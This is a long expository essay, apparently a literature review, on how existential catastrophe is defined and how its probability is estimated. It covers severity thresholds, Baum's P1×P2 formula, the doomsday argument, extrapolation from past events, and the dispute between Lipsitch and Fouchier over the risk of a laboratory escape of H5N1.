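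The problem gets worse if Amina is unsure of her own values. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the farming society should and should not count. She might add half of its 4% to her 1% and report 3%. That figure mixes her moral doubt with her beliefs about war and famine, and nobody else can separate them. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research organisation Forethought, makes the related argument that dividing futures into those with nearly all the possible value and those with almost none is not robust to moral uncertainty.

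### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Philosophers have studied this mixture of description and evaluation in more ordinary words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* defines a thick concept as a specific evaluative concept that is also substantially descriptive, such as courage, betrayal or murder. "Good" and "wrong" are thin, because they evaluate while describing very little. Bernard Williams, who introduced the label, held that thick concepts are guided by the world, since the facts determine whether they apply, and guide action, since they often give people a reason to act.

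"Existential catastrophe" fits this account fairly well. A bad event is an existential catastrophe only if it does lasting damage to humanity as a whole, just as a bad act is selfish only if the person puts themselves ahead of others. People who accept that an event would be an existential catastrophe also usually think they have a reason to prevent it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* describes a long dispute over whether someone can accept a term's description and refuse its evaluation. Philippa Foot argued that this is not always possible. She thought that anyone who grants that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude, and "rude" is a criticism. Her critics replied that people can grant that an act is an overt sexual display without condemning it, although by Foot's reasoning they would have to call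 it lewd and so think it bad in some way. At most, they have to accept the word "lewd" in a neutral sense, perhaps with scare quotes.

Someone who would not regret human extinction is in the same position. They can agree that a virus would kill everyone and still refuse to call this a catastrophe, or use the field's term in scare quotes. Their refusal doesn't prove that the term fails to apply. Foot's defenders can reply that a dried plum is still a prune even if someone who agrees that it is a dried plum refuses to call it one. This reply is weaker for "existential catastrophe", because people who reject that term are rejecting the judgement that comes with it.

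Another possibility is that the term has a dual character, like "artist". In one sense, a person who makes sculptures for a living is an artist. In another sense, only someone who lives up to an ideal of what artists should be or do is an artist. A person can be an artist in either sense without being one in the other. Some philosophers think such a word has two independent dimensions of meaning, while others think it stands for different concepts on different occasions. Beard and colleagues' phrase "both normative and non-normative" would fit either account.

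Which of these accounts is right affects what researchers can do about the problem. If "existential catastrophe" merely has two meanings, an author can say which one they intend. If the term fuses description and evaluation, it may have no purely descriptive substitute. Many philosophers read an argument by John McDowell as showing that no non-evaluative description is both necessary and sufficient for applying a thick term. If so, any substitute would sometimes include the wrong cases or leave out the right ones. This is at least consistent with experience in the field, where the forecasting definition with limits on output and population excluded a permanent dictatorship over billions of people. A more careful definition might succeed, but its author would presumably test it by checking whether it covered all the outcomes that seemed terrible.

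### Fixing a threshold

A practical forecaster might set aside the philosophical question and choose a minimum severity. The probability of existential catastrophe is then the probability that some event exceeds that minimum, as Baum notes in his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. Amina, Boris and Chandra all report 1% if the minimum is extinction, and 5% if it is the permanent loss of industrial society.

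Social scientists do something similar when they measure poverty. A government chooses a poverty line partly because of a view about what a decent life requires. If it raises the line, the number of poor households goes up overnight, though nobody has lost any money. But once the line is fixed, two statisticians with opposite politics should count the same households. Their values may affect which line they would have chosen, without affecting the count. (Values can also affect how much evidence an assessor demands before accepting a figure, but that problem arises wherever the line is.)

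This is enough to make two forecasts comparable, but it does not make the choice of threshold neutral. Greaves explains that a person who replaces evaluative words with descriptive ones picks a description that they believe captures the important cases. Their choice depends on their own values and beliefs about the facts, so someone else may find that the new definition differs greatly from the old one. Boris would regard "extinction" as a poor substitute for "existential catastrophe", while Amina would find it nearly perfect.

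Bostrom wrote that even the worst disasters so far were "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, though tragic for the people affected. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls his strict threshold for existential catastrophe callous because it excludes the large-scale violence of the past and present, and says the threshold is too high to be useful. The charge of callousness is partly unfair, because a category for events that ruin the whole future needn't imply that smaller ones are unimportant. But a high threshold does affect which disasters get attention, and people who care most about preventing mass violence could reasonably want a lower one.

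The name also causes confusion, because the public hears it more often than the definition. Cremer and Kemp point out that the media repeatedly report Ord's one in six as the chance of extinction, although he meant something broader. A more descriptive label, such as "population below one million", would avoid that mistake but wouldn't convey why the outcome matters.

Greaves doubts that a descriptive definition would help people with different values to talk to each other, and she sees no clear advantage either way. If the definition is evaluative, they agree that any existential catastrophe would be terrible but disagree about which events count as one. If it is descriptive, they agree about which events count but disagree about how bad those events would be.

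That may well be right for conversation, but the descriptive version seems better for publishing an estimate, because people with other values can use the result. Boris's 5% is of little use to Amina unless he tells her how much of it is extinction. If he publishes 1% for extinction and 4% for the farming society, she and Chandra can each add up the parts they care about. Boris still has to decide which outcomes deserve a separate figure, and a long list would soon become unmanageable, but he can report a number without first deciding how valuable a farming life is.

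### Separating the study of risk from its ethics

Cremer and Kemp want to turn this kind of separation into a rule for the whole field. When they wrote the first version of *Democratising Risk*, in 2021, Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at CSER. Their target is what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs:

- transhumanism, which sees value in exploring posthuman ways of living;
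- total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest possible sum of well-being;
- strong longtermism, which holds that in some situations people ought to choose whatever is expected to have the best effect on the far future.

Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold all three views. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey measured what the public thinks about the far future, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist premises if asked. They accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but argue that it is risky and undemocratic for a field that speaks for all of humanity to rely on a single unrepresentative view.

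Bostrom's approach counts a nuclear war that soon kills everyone as an existential catastrophe. It also counts a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress, because humanity never reaches technological maturity in either case. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* objects that the term covers even a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies. It proposes asking separately how many people will live in the future and how well they will live.

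Bostrom can reply that two outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad, just as two students can fail an exam with very different marks. But his rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe treats them alike, so only people who don't use the rule can give this reply.

Ord's definition looks more neutral, since it leaves "potential" open. He proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level and then hold a "Long Reflection", in which people patiently discuss together what humanity's potential is. Cremer and Kemp think this order is wrong, because people must know what humanity's potential is before they can tell what threatens it. They grant that an asteroid strike would remove good options on almost anyone's view. Their objection is therefore weak against work on extinction but much stronger in cases like the farming society, where Amina and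 Boris would have to hold part of the Long Reflection before they could agree on whether there was a threat.

Cremer and Kemp also doubt that the open definitions are neutral in practice. They read Ord as using "civilisational collapse" for a permanent return to non-agricultural life, which would mean that Boris's farming society has not collapsed. They complain that Ord never explains why farming, cities, writing or states should bring humanity closer to its potential. Someone who values virtue, freedom or equality might not mind losing industry. In one respect Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's commitment to technological maturity, because readers can see it and reject it, whereas an abstract definition can bring in moral assumptions that the researcher hasn't noticed.

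They propose dividing the subject into four areas:

- extinction ethics, the study of how good or bad human extinction would be;
- existential ethics, the study of the ethical implications of different forms of society, now and in the far future;
- catastrophic risks, the study of what contributes to global catastrophes and how probable they are;
- extinction risks, the study of what contributes to the probability of human extinction.

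They think scientists can study catastrophic and extinction risks without waiting for philosophers to settle the ethics. They say risk analysis will always be at least partly subjective and value-laden, but they hope that precise definitions and openly stated assumptions will make it more objective.

In the example, people who study extinction risks would report 1%, and people who study catastrophic risks would estimate the chance of a war or famine that could reduce humanity to farming. People who study existential ethics would consider whether a permanent farming society would be a tragedy on the scale of extinction. The three assessors would still disagree about that question, but their disagreement would no longer look like a dispute over probabilities.

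The separation could also change policy advice. Cremer and Kemp note that transhumanists see slower technological progress as a risk, while other people see the danger in speeding it up. A single figure for existential risk that included permanent stagnation might therefore support faster progress, and readers who would be content with stagnation might not realise that the figure counted it as a catastrophe.

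### What holds the category together

The problem with this proposal is that extinction and permanent dictatorship belong in the same category only because of a value judgement. Greaves calls the point of discussing existential catastrophes "essentially evaluative", since they are important to discuss only because they would be so bad. Extinction would leave nobody alive, whereas a dictatorship might rule over billions. A descriptive phrase that covered both, such as "a permanent change that affects everyone", would also cover the eradication of smallpox. Extinction and permanent dictatorship are alike in that most of the good that the future might have held would be lost. Without that judgement, a researcher has no reason to group these events or to prioritise them.

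Cremer and Kemp could accept all of this and give up the category. Researchers would then study extinction and global catastrophe under plain descriptions, because nearly everyone agrees that both are worth avoiding. Permanent dictatorship would be studied within existential ethics, where Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject. This seems workable, but funders would still have to compare these outcomes. For example, a foundation choosing between work on asteroids and work on preventing tyranny has to weigh mass death against mass oppression, and it can't do that from their separate probabilities alone.

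Greaves's suggestion for scientific settings is close to theirs. She would keep "existential catastrophe" as an evaluative term and use the ethical discussion to pick out particular events, such as a permanent takeover made possible by artificial intelligence. Scientists could then analyse those events in less loaded language. The daily work would be much the same under either plan, because researchers would still estimate the chance of a plainly described event.

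The plans leave open who should choose the events. Cremer and Kemp want a much wider public to take part, but laypeople's views on how bad extinction would be may be relatively unstable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019). The paper reports that fairly small changes to its questions led more people to focus on the long-term consequences of extinction instead of the immediate harm. It attributes the instability partly to most people not having thought much about the subject before. This is a reason to prefer the long deliberation that Cremer and Kemp recommend to a single opinion poll, though whoever organises the deliberation will also have to frame the question.

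## How probability depends on severity

However a group decides which outcomes to count, somebody must then estimate how likely a given hazard is to produce one of them. In his reply to the survey, Baum splits this estimate in two:

P_EC = P1 × P2

P_EC is the probability that some event causes an existential catastrophe within a stated period. P1 is the probability that the event happens, and P2 is the probability that, if it happens, the harm reaches the severity threshold.

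The formula is an application of a basic rule of probability. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Here the first is that the event occurs, and the second is that its severity, S, is at least as great as the threshold, S_T. So

P2 = P(S ≥ S_T | the event happens)

To find P2, an assessor estimates how likely each possible severity of the event is. On a graph with severity along the bottom, these estimates form a curve, and the threshold is a vertical line. P2 is the share of the area under the curve that lies to the right of the line. If the assessor moves the line further right, P2 shrinks, although the curve stays the same. No event can kill more than 100% of people, so when the threshold is extinction, all the probability of extinction lies exactly on the line. The formula therefore needs "at least" rather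 than "more than".

P2 differs from average severity. Suppose one hazard always kills 10% of humanity, while another kills 2% nine times out of ten and 82% the tenth time. Both kill 10% on average. If the threshold is the death of half of humanity, P2 is zero for the first hazard and 10% for the second.

### One war, two thresholds

Suppose that a nuclear war has a 1% chance of starting in any year. Imagine a thousand such wars with different targets, numbers of weapons and seasons. Civilisation survives in 800 of them, collapses but leaves some people alive in 198, and everyone dies in the other two. P2 is 20% if the threshold is collapse, since extinction also counts, and 0.2% if the threshold is extinction.

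| Threshold | P1, per year | P2 | P1 × P2, per year | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 1% | 20% | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 | about 18% |
| Extinction | 1% | 0.2% | 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000 | about 0.2% |

The last column assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. An assessor who believed these numbers could put the chance that nuclear war causes a catastrophe this century at 18% or at 0.2%, depending on how severe an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe.

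The chance of the war itself over a century is about 63%. The claims in the survey that state no level of harm are also estimates of P1 alone, so comparing them with estimates of P_EC requires a P2.

### Two kinds of expertise

To estimate P1 for nuclear war, a researcher studies past crises, false alarms, and the people and machines that control the weapons. Estimating P2 requires knowledge of fires, soot, weather and crops, and of how governments respond to food shortages, and few people know both subjects well.

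*Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* describes deep uncertainty about both the likelihood of nuclear war and its consequences. Assessments of the likelihood rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. The electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions might cause anything from minor electrical disturbances to the complete collapse of the power grid.

The same policy can also affect both probabilities. Suppose a treaty removes most warheads and halves P2 for collapse, from 20% to 10%. If smaller arsenals deter attackers less, so that P1 rises from 1% to 3%, the yearly risk of collapse goes up from 0.2% to 0.3%. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* warns that we often do not know whether a proposal such as reducing arsenals would help or do harm overall.

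With asteroids, researchers know far more about P1 than about P2. Astronomers can estimate how often objects of a given size hit the Earth. But *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold* (Baum, 2018) found that the literature concentrates on the physical and environmental effects of a collision, even though researchers recognise the human consequences as a major uncertainty. In a NASA presentation, Mathias (2019) described the baseline model of an impact's global effects as "completely based on assumptions", although global effects are the largest hazard in the assessments that use the model. Multiplying P1 by P2 therefore gives a result that is still mostly an assumption, even if P1 is estimated carefully.

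### What becomes of the survivors

P2 is even harder to estimate if only permanent harm counts, because the assessor must predict what the survivors and their descendants will do. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) divides the problem into stages.

Survivors would first need food and water. Most people now depend on civilisation for both, so subsistence farmers, hunter-gatherers and anyone who had stocked a bunker might do best. Enough survivors would then have to live close enough together to have children. Estimates of the smallest population likely to last for many generations range from 150 to 40,000 people. Bands of perhaps 70 people may have first settled the Americas and Polynesia, but they arrived in places with plenty to eat.

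Baum and colleagues think that farming would probably survive or return, since people would remember how to farm and still have productive crops. If it did not return quickly, the climate could become an obstacle. People with minds much like ours seem to have lived through three warm periods between ice ages in the past 300,000 years, and they developed farming only in the latest, which has had an unusually stable climate. One warm period in three might therefore be suitable for developing farming, although three cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

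They are less confident about industry. It arose only once, in Britain, perhaps because several favourable conditions coincided. A second industrial revolution would lack the most accessible coal and ores, though the survivors could use water power and salvage metal from ruined cities. Baum and colleagues tentatively judge that industry, once lost, has about an even chance of returning. If every collapse destroys industry, then P2 for the invented war would be about 10% for a permanent loss of industrial civilisation, half the figure for collapse of any duration.

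Extinction seems much harder to reach. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* quotes the researcher Luisa Rodriguez on a disaster that kills 90% of people, wrecks infrastructure and severely changes the climate. She thinks it very unlikely to lead directly to extinction, with a probability between 0.01 and 0.1. According to another estimate quoted there, extinction becomes more likely than not only when 99.999% to 99.9999% of people die, leaving 80,000 to 8,000 survivors. These figures are guesses about conditions nobody has experienced, but they suggest that an assessor can't infer extinction, or even permanent collapse, from an enormous death toll alone.

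### An uncertain threshold

A commentator on Baum's reply pointed out that an assessor may be unsure how many deaths would make recovery impossible, as well as how many people a war would kill. Baum's formula has a single threshold, but the assessor can consider several and give each a probability.

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the probability that a war causes an unrecoverable collapse. She thinks the threshold for such a collapse might be the death of 50%, 90% or 99% of humanity, and for each threshold she estimates how likely a war is to kill at least that many people. All the numbers are invented.

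| Deaths that would prevent recovery | Probability that this is the threshold | Chance that a war reaches it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.040 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

The products add up to a P2 of 0.103. With P1 at 1% a year, the risk is about 0.1% a year. If she had used only the most likely threshold, P2 would have been 0.08. The lowest threshold accounts for more than half of the total, even though she gives it only a 20% chance of being correct. Efforts to improve this estimate should therefore probably start by asking whether humanity could recover from losing half its population.

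The calculation assumes that the threshold and the death toll are independent, but they might not be. A larger war would kill more people and also destroy more of what the survivors needed to rebuild, so fewer deaths might be enough to prevent recovery. The assessor would then have to estimate the chance that the death toll would pass each possible threshold, assuming that threshold was the true one.

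Averaging suits doubt about a fact, such as how many deaths would prevent recovery, but not doubt about values, such as Amina's about the farming society. The commentator accepted that an assessor could include doubt about the threshold in P2, and was less sure that separating it would help in practice. Separating it does at least let readers see that the 0.103 comes from values ranging from 0.01 to 0.30.

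Asteroid researchers express the threshold for a global catastrophe as the size of the asteroid. In a model quoted in a 2010 National Academies report, impacts above this threshold account for about half of all expected deaths. The model's average of 91 deaths a year assumes a threshold well below the best estimate at the time, which was an asteroid three kilometres across. Larger asteroids hit the Earth less often, so a higher threshold would presumably lower the average, even if the estimated number of asteroids stayed the same.

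### Slow catastrophes

Baum's reply discusses two complications in the relation between probability and severity. One is that catastrophes happen at different speeds. The formula works best for an event that clearly either happens or doesn't, such as a nuclear war. A gradual process such as global warming has no clear start. Because global warming is already under way, P1 is close to 1 and nearly all the uncertainty is in P2.

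Severity is also harder to measure when harm builds up slowly. If the world's population fell by 40% in a year, factories, hospitals and food supplies would probably fail in many places. The same fall over a century would be a decline of about half a per cent a year, which smaller families could cause without any disaster. A threshold based only on the size of the loss does not distinguish between these two cases. Some definitions avoid this by requiring the loss to be sudden, or to happen within years or decades, but they then exclude a slow collapse that eventually does as much damage.

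The speed of a catastrophe can affect P2 in either direction. Baum and colleagues point out that a slow catastrophe gives people more time to adapt, but the new conditions may last longer. The smoke from a nuclear war would clear within years, whereas the effects of greenhouse gases persist for centuries. People may also feel less urgency about a gradual change and so waste the extra time.

### Catastrophes that coincide

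The other complication is that several catastrophes may strike at once. Suppose that civilisation collapses if the world loses 30% of its food supply in a year, and that a pandemic that keeps farm workers at home would cut the supply by 20%, as would a large volcanic eruption. Neither reaches the threshold alone, so P2 is zero for each. An analyst who calculates P1 × P2 for each hazard and adds the results gets a total risk of zero, even though both hazards in the same year could cause collapse.

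If both happen in the same year, the pandemic cuts the food supply to 80% and the eruption removes a fifth of what remains, so the world loses 36% of its food and civilisation collapses. With a 2% yearly chance of the pandemic and a 1% chance of the eruption, the chance of both is 0.02% a year if they are independent. But the hungry and displaced survivors of an eruption might be more vulnerable to disease. If the eruption raised the chance of a pandemic that year to 20%, the chance of both would be 0.2%, ten times as high.

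Adding probabilities can also overstate the total. If two unrelated hazards each have a 10% chance of causing collapse this century, the chance that at least one does is 19%, because the sum of 20% double-counts the cases in which both would. The error is small when the probabilities are small. Missing an interaction between hazards can be much more serious, since that interaction may be the only way to reach the threshold.

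Baum's asteroid paper considers a specific interaction between risks, in which a military mistakes an asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliates. When announcing the paper, Baum mentioned a recent asteroid explosion near an American air base in Greenland. An asteroid far too small to threaten civilisation directly could therefore start a war that threatened it. An analyst would have to count this scenario exactly once, under either asteroids or nuclear war.

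The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) identifies climate change and artificial intelligence as the processes most able to create, modify or amplify other hazards. A probability estimate for either one alone would leave out much of this influence.

Bruce Tonn and Donald MacGregor studied a "singular chain of events", in which one catastrophe after another strikes humanity, and found it difficult to reach extinction unless one of the events was decisive by itself. Baum and colleagues, who discuss the study, find the reasoning compelling but note that unprecedented scenarios are hard to assess. Coincidence may therefore matter more for estimates of collapse than for estimates of extinction.

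### Three stages to extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path into three stages instead of two. A hazard must first cause a catastrophe. The damage must then spread or grow until the catastrophe is global, and finally it must kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to last. The probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

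where c is the probability of the initial catastrophe, g is the probability that it becomes global if it starts, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Baum's P1 corresponds roughly to c, and his P2, with extinction as the threshold, to g × e. In the invented war, c is 1% a year. If 20% of wars become global catastrophes and 1% of those lead to extinction, P2 is 0.2% and p is 0.002% a year, as before.

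The extra stage helps people see where they could intervene. Prevention lowers c, a response to the growing damage lowers g, and resilience among survivors lowers e. Halving any one of them halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which is easiest to halve. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 because nobody can contain the damage after it hits, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food. An epidemic grows gradually, so an early response might lower g a lot.

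Nuclear wars that begin and end differently need different defences. In one example, a faulty warning system triggers a war, and the resulting cold kills everyone by making farming impossible. In another, a conventional war turns nuclear, civilisation never recovers, and centuries later the remaining people die in a disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided. Stored food might save people in the first case, but in the second the survivors' descendants would need the knowledge and tools to rebuild.

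The model covers only extinction, so a permanent dictatorship counts only if it eventually leads to extinction. Its formula also leaves out interactions between hazards and between defences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example that travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment. They also stress that one catastrophe can weaken the defences against the next, so two in quick succession might cause extinction when neither would have alone.

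Their analogy is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on an airport runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to this one, and the congestion prevented controllers from keeping taxiing planes away from those taking off. Estimates of c, g and e for each hazard in normal times would miss an equivalent sequence on a global scale.

### Climate change and the dispute over P2

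Nobody in this literature doubts that the climate is warming, so the disagreement about climate change as a global catastrophic risk is almost entirely about P2. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that uncertainty about the harm is a reason to take the risk more seriously. He defines a global catastrophic risk as anything that has any chance of exceeding the severity threshold, and he calls the risk non-trivial if that chance is at least some unspecified minimum.

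A wider spread of possible severities usually puts more probability above the threshold. Suppose severity follows a bell curve with an average of 20 on some scale, and the threshold is 50. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 10, P2 is about 0.13%. If it is 20, P2 is about 6.7%, roughly fifty times higher.

The effect reverses if the average lies above the threshold. With an average of 60, the same increase in spread would reduce P2 from 84% to 69%. Baum also notes that extra uncertainty does not raise P2 if it concerns only the milder outcomes. His argument fits climate change because most people who study it expect the average harm to fall short of a global catastrophe, while the worst cases remain poorly understood.

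Baum criticises Ord's treatment of extreme heat. Ord finds that people could still survive in some coastal and high places after 20°C of warming. He calls this an unparalleled tragedy, but finds it hard to see how any realistic level of heat stress could cause an existential catastrophe. Baum replies that people might fail to survive even where survival was possible, for example because the cooler places had poor soil. If survival is possible, P2 is less than 1, but it isn't necessarily small.

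Baum blames Ord's definition, which he reads as excluding any event that people could survive. That reading seems too strict, since Ord counts nuclear winter as an existential risk even though he thinks people in places such as New Zealand could survive it. Baum's point about heat does not depend on this reading.

Baum also criticizes a 2021 article by SJ Beard and six co-authors. *Assessing climate change's contribution to global catastrophic risk* says there is no "clear and credible mechanism" by which climate change could cause a global catastrophe, and contrasts climate change with nuclear winter. Baum thinks the two are more alike than that. Early research on nuclear winter found cooling of up to 35°C, but later models found about 10°C. Carl Sagan's influential 1983 article based its claim that agriculture would be devastated on a private communication with two people. And just as people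 might survive extreme heat with air conditioning, they might survive extreme cold with indoor heating and stored food.

In both cases the mechanism is clearest in the most extreme scenarios. A war between India and Pakistan, or more moderate warming, would probably need a chain of further events to pass the threshold, such as a famine that leads to epidemics or armed conflict. These chains are much harder to assess, but they could account for much of the risk. For example, if moderate warming has a 90% chance and a P2 of 1%, it contributes 0.9 percentage points. If extreme warming has a 10% chance and a P2 of 10%, it contributes 1 percentage point, for a total of 1.9%.

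Baum concludes that climate change should count as a non-trivial global catastrophic risk until research shows otherwise. This standard puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to exclude a hazard, and many other poorly understood hazards would meet it. Baum says that he is not estimating P2 and that his comparison with nuclear winter does not imply that the two risks are equally large. *Existential Change*, a chapter on climate change, likewise rejects the yes-or-no question of whether climate change is an existential threat and treats it as a matter of likelihood.

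Baum suggests that it may be more productive to think of climate change as a factor in other risks than as a separate risk. Droughts could make a war more likely, which would raise P1 for war, and poor harvests could leave less food in reserve if war came, which would raise P2. An analyst who included both effects in the estimate for nuclear war and again in a separate figure for climate change would count the same deaths twice.

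## Estimates from abstract arguments, past data and models

Five of the ten estimation methods that Beard and colleagues surveyed do not depend mainly on asking people for their opinions: abstract arguments, extrapolation from past data, fault trees, Bayesian networks, and large models adapted from other fields. All five still involve judgement, usually where data are lacking.

### The doomsday argument

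The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used only humanity's age to estimate how long it will last. His method is one version of the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie and the physicist Brandon Carter also developed. Gott assumed that we are observing humanity at a random moment in its history, so there is a 95% chance that this moment falls in the middle 95% of that history.

Suppose humanity is 200,000 years old. If 2.5% of its history has passed, its total lifespan is 200,000 divided by 0.025, or 8 million years, and 7.8 million years remain. If 97.5% has passed, the total is about 205,100 years, and about 5,100 remain. Gott's 95% range for humanity's future is therefore 5,100 years to 7.8 million years.

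The same reasoning gives a probability for any shorter period. If humanity has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

P = t / (t + T)

For the next century this is 100 divided by 200,100, or about 0.05%. But the survey cites a version of the argument by Simpson (2016) that gives a 20% chance that humanity will not survive the century, which is 400 times as high.

Counting people instead of years can give a very different answer. About 100 billion people have lived so far, and at the current rate another 13 billion will be born in the next century. If each of us is a random member of the human race, the chance that humanity ends before those 13 billion are born is 13 divided by 113, or about 12%. The answers differ because a century is a tiny part of human history so far but includes a large number of births. The argument gives no reason to choose one count over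 the other.

The argument also assumes that we know nothing else about where we are in human history. For a ten-year-old child, Gott's formula predicts, with 95% confidence, between three months and 390 more years of life. We would not use it for a child, because we know how long people live. We have no such record for civilisations, but we do know something about nuclear weapons, asteroids and medicine, which the formula does not include.

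Someone who used Gott's formula when humanity was 1,000 years old would have predicted at most 39,000 more years, which was much too low. Gott can reply that a 95% range should be wrong for 5% of observers, and that the earliest humans were among them. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it gives us no way to tell whether we are among the 5% too.

Beard and colleagues rate abstract arguments very low for rigour but think such arguments can help people choose a Bayesian prior. Leslie used the doomsday argument this way. An assessor might start from 0.05% or 12% and then revise the figure using what is known about particular hazards.

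Other abstract arguments have produced even less. The Great Filter argument connects humanity's chance of extinction to whether intelligent life exists on other planets. Several authors cite a probability based on this argument from a 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani, but Beard and colleagues found that Pisani never published the paper and that no copy was available online.

### Counting past events

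Extrapolation is simplest when the event has happened several times. The analyst counts the events in a record, divides by the number of years it covers, and assumes that the rate will stay the same. With a rate of λ events a year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

*Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) lists four volcanic eruptions in the past 100,000 years that ejected at least a trillion tons of material, the usual threshold for a "super-eruption". That is an average of one every 25,000 years. A statistical analysis by Rougier and colleagues, which Baum cites, gives about one every 17,000 years, or a 0.6% chance per century. Beard and colleagues report that existential risk researchers often cite a higher estimate that many volcanologists consider pessimistic.

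These figures give the chance of an eruption, not of a global catastrophe. Toba, in Indonesia, erupted about ten times the threshold amount some 74,000 years ago, and humans survived. Baum notes that nobody has studied how large an eruption would have to be to make civilisation collapse.

Short records leave the rate of rare events uncertain. In 1859 a solar storm known as the Carrington event disrupted telegraph systems, and a storm of similar size followed in 1921. Two storms in about 160 years suggest one every 80 years, but they are also consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every 22 years to one every 660 years, using a standard 95% range. Baum collects published estimates of one every 100, 150 and 500 years, which all fall within that range. The geophysicist Jeffrey Love, comparing his own estimate with another, concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly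 unlikely and surprisingly likely".

Even the number of past events can depend on how people measure them. Fan and colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills at least 0.1% of the world's people at 1.6%. When Baum was writing, 0.1% was about 7.8 million people. The official COVID-19 death toll was 5.5 million in January 2022, while an estimate that included unrecorded deaths was 12.7 million. COVID-19 would count as such a pandemic only under the higher estimate.

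### Fitting a curve to smaller events

If the record contains only small events, the analyst can fit a curve to them and extend it to larger ones. Many researchers use a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size x is proportional to x^(−α). The exponent α determines how quickly this chance falls as x increases. The space scientist Pete Riley used a power law for solar storms and estimated that one like the Carrington event happens about once a century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used one for deaths from biological weapons.

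When the curve is extended far beyond the data, a small change in the exponent α can change the estimate greatly. Suppose attacks that kill at least 1,000 people happen once every ten years. An attack that kills at least a billion, a million times as many, would then happen once every 10,000 years if α is 0.5, but once every 10 million years if α is 1. Data from a few dozen small attacks might not be enough to tell these exponents apart.

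The choice of curve can matter even more. In a 2008 Chicago Actuarial Association publication, G. Bagus assumed that deaths from influenza pandemics follow an exponential distribution, which makes very large events much rarer than a power law does. With an exponential curve fitted to the invented attacks, an attack that killed a billion people would practically never happen. The analyst also assumes that the same process produces small and huge attacks, but a group that poisons a water supply may have little in common with a state that releases a contagious virus.

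### The laboratory-escape dispute

An event with no precedent may still consist of steps that have happened separately. An analyst can then estimate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each given the ones before it, as Hellman did for nuclear war. A dispute about influenza research shows how much such an estimate can depend on its inputs.

Virologists had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) used "potential pandemic pathogen" to mean a pathogen that might be highly contagious and deadly and is not currently present in humans. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) argued against creating such pathogens. They multiplied the probability that a laboratory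 worker would catch the virus by the probability that the infection would then spread.

They based the chance of infection on accidents reported to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from 2004 to 2010. Over 2,044 laboratory-years, workers in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, caught four infections, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They put the chance that an infection would spread at 5% to 60%. *Gain-of-Function Research* reports the result as a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory per year of a pandemic that would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people.

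The virologist Ron Fouchier, who did such research at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, replied in 2015. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, kept the two steps but argued that the inputs ignored the precautions in his laboratory. He started from the same four infections, counted per worker, and made seven adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | Step it affects | Risk divided by |
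|---|---|---|
| None of the four infections involved a virus, so he assumed fewer than one | Infection | 4 |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | Infection | 10 |
| Vaccination of workers | Infection | about 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any suspected exposure | Infection | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | Spread | 100 |
| Quarantine cuts a worker's contacts from about 100 to one at most | Spread | 100 |
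| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not humans | Spread | 2 |

Together these reduce the risk by a factor of about 11 million. Fouchier concluded that in a laboratory with ten workers, an infection that spreads would occur less than once every 33 billion years. His estimate per laboratory is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, partly because his laboratory had fewer workers than their average one.

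Most of the gap comes from what happens after a worker catches the virus. Fouchier's changes to the chance of infection reduce the risk by a factor of about 570, and his changes to the chance of spread reduce it by a factor of 20,000. His figures for vaccines and drugs came from medical studies. He acknowledged that nobody had measured the effect of the cabinets and training, and assumed a factor of at least ten.

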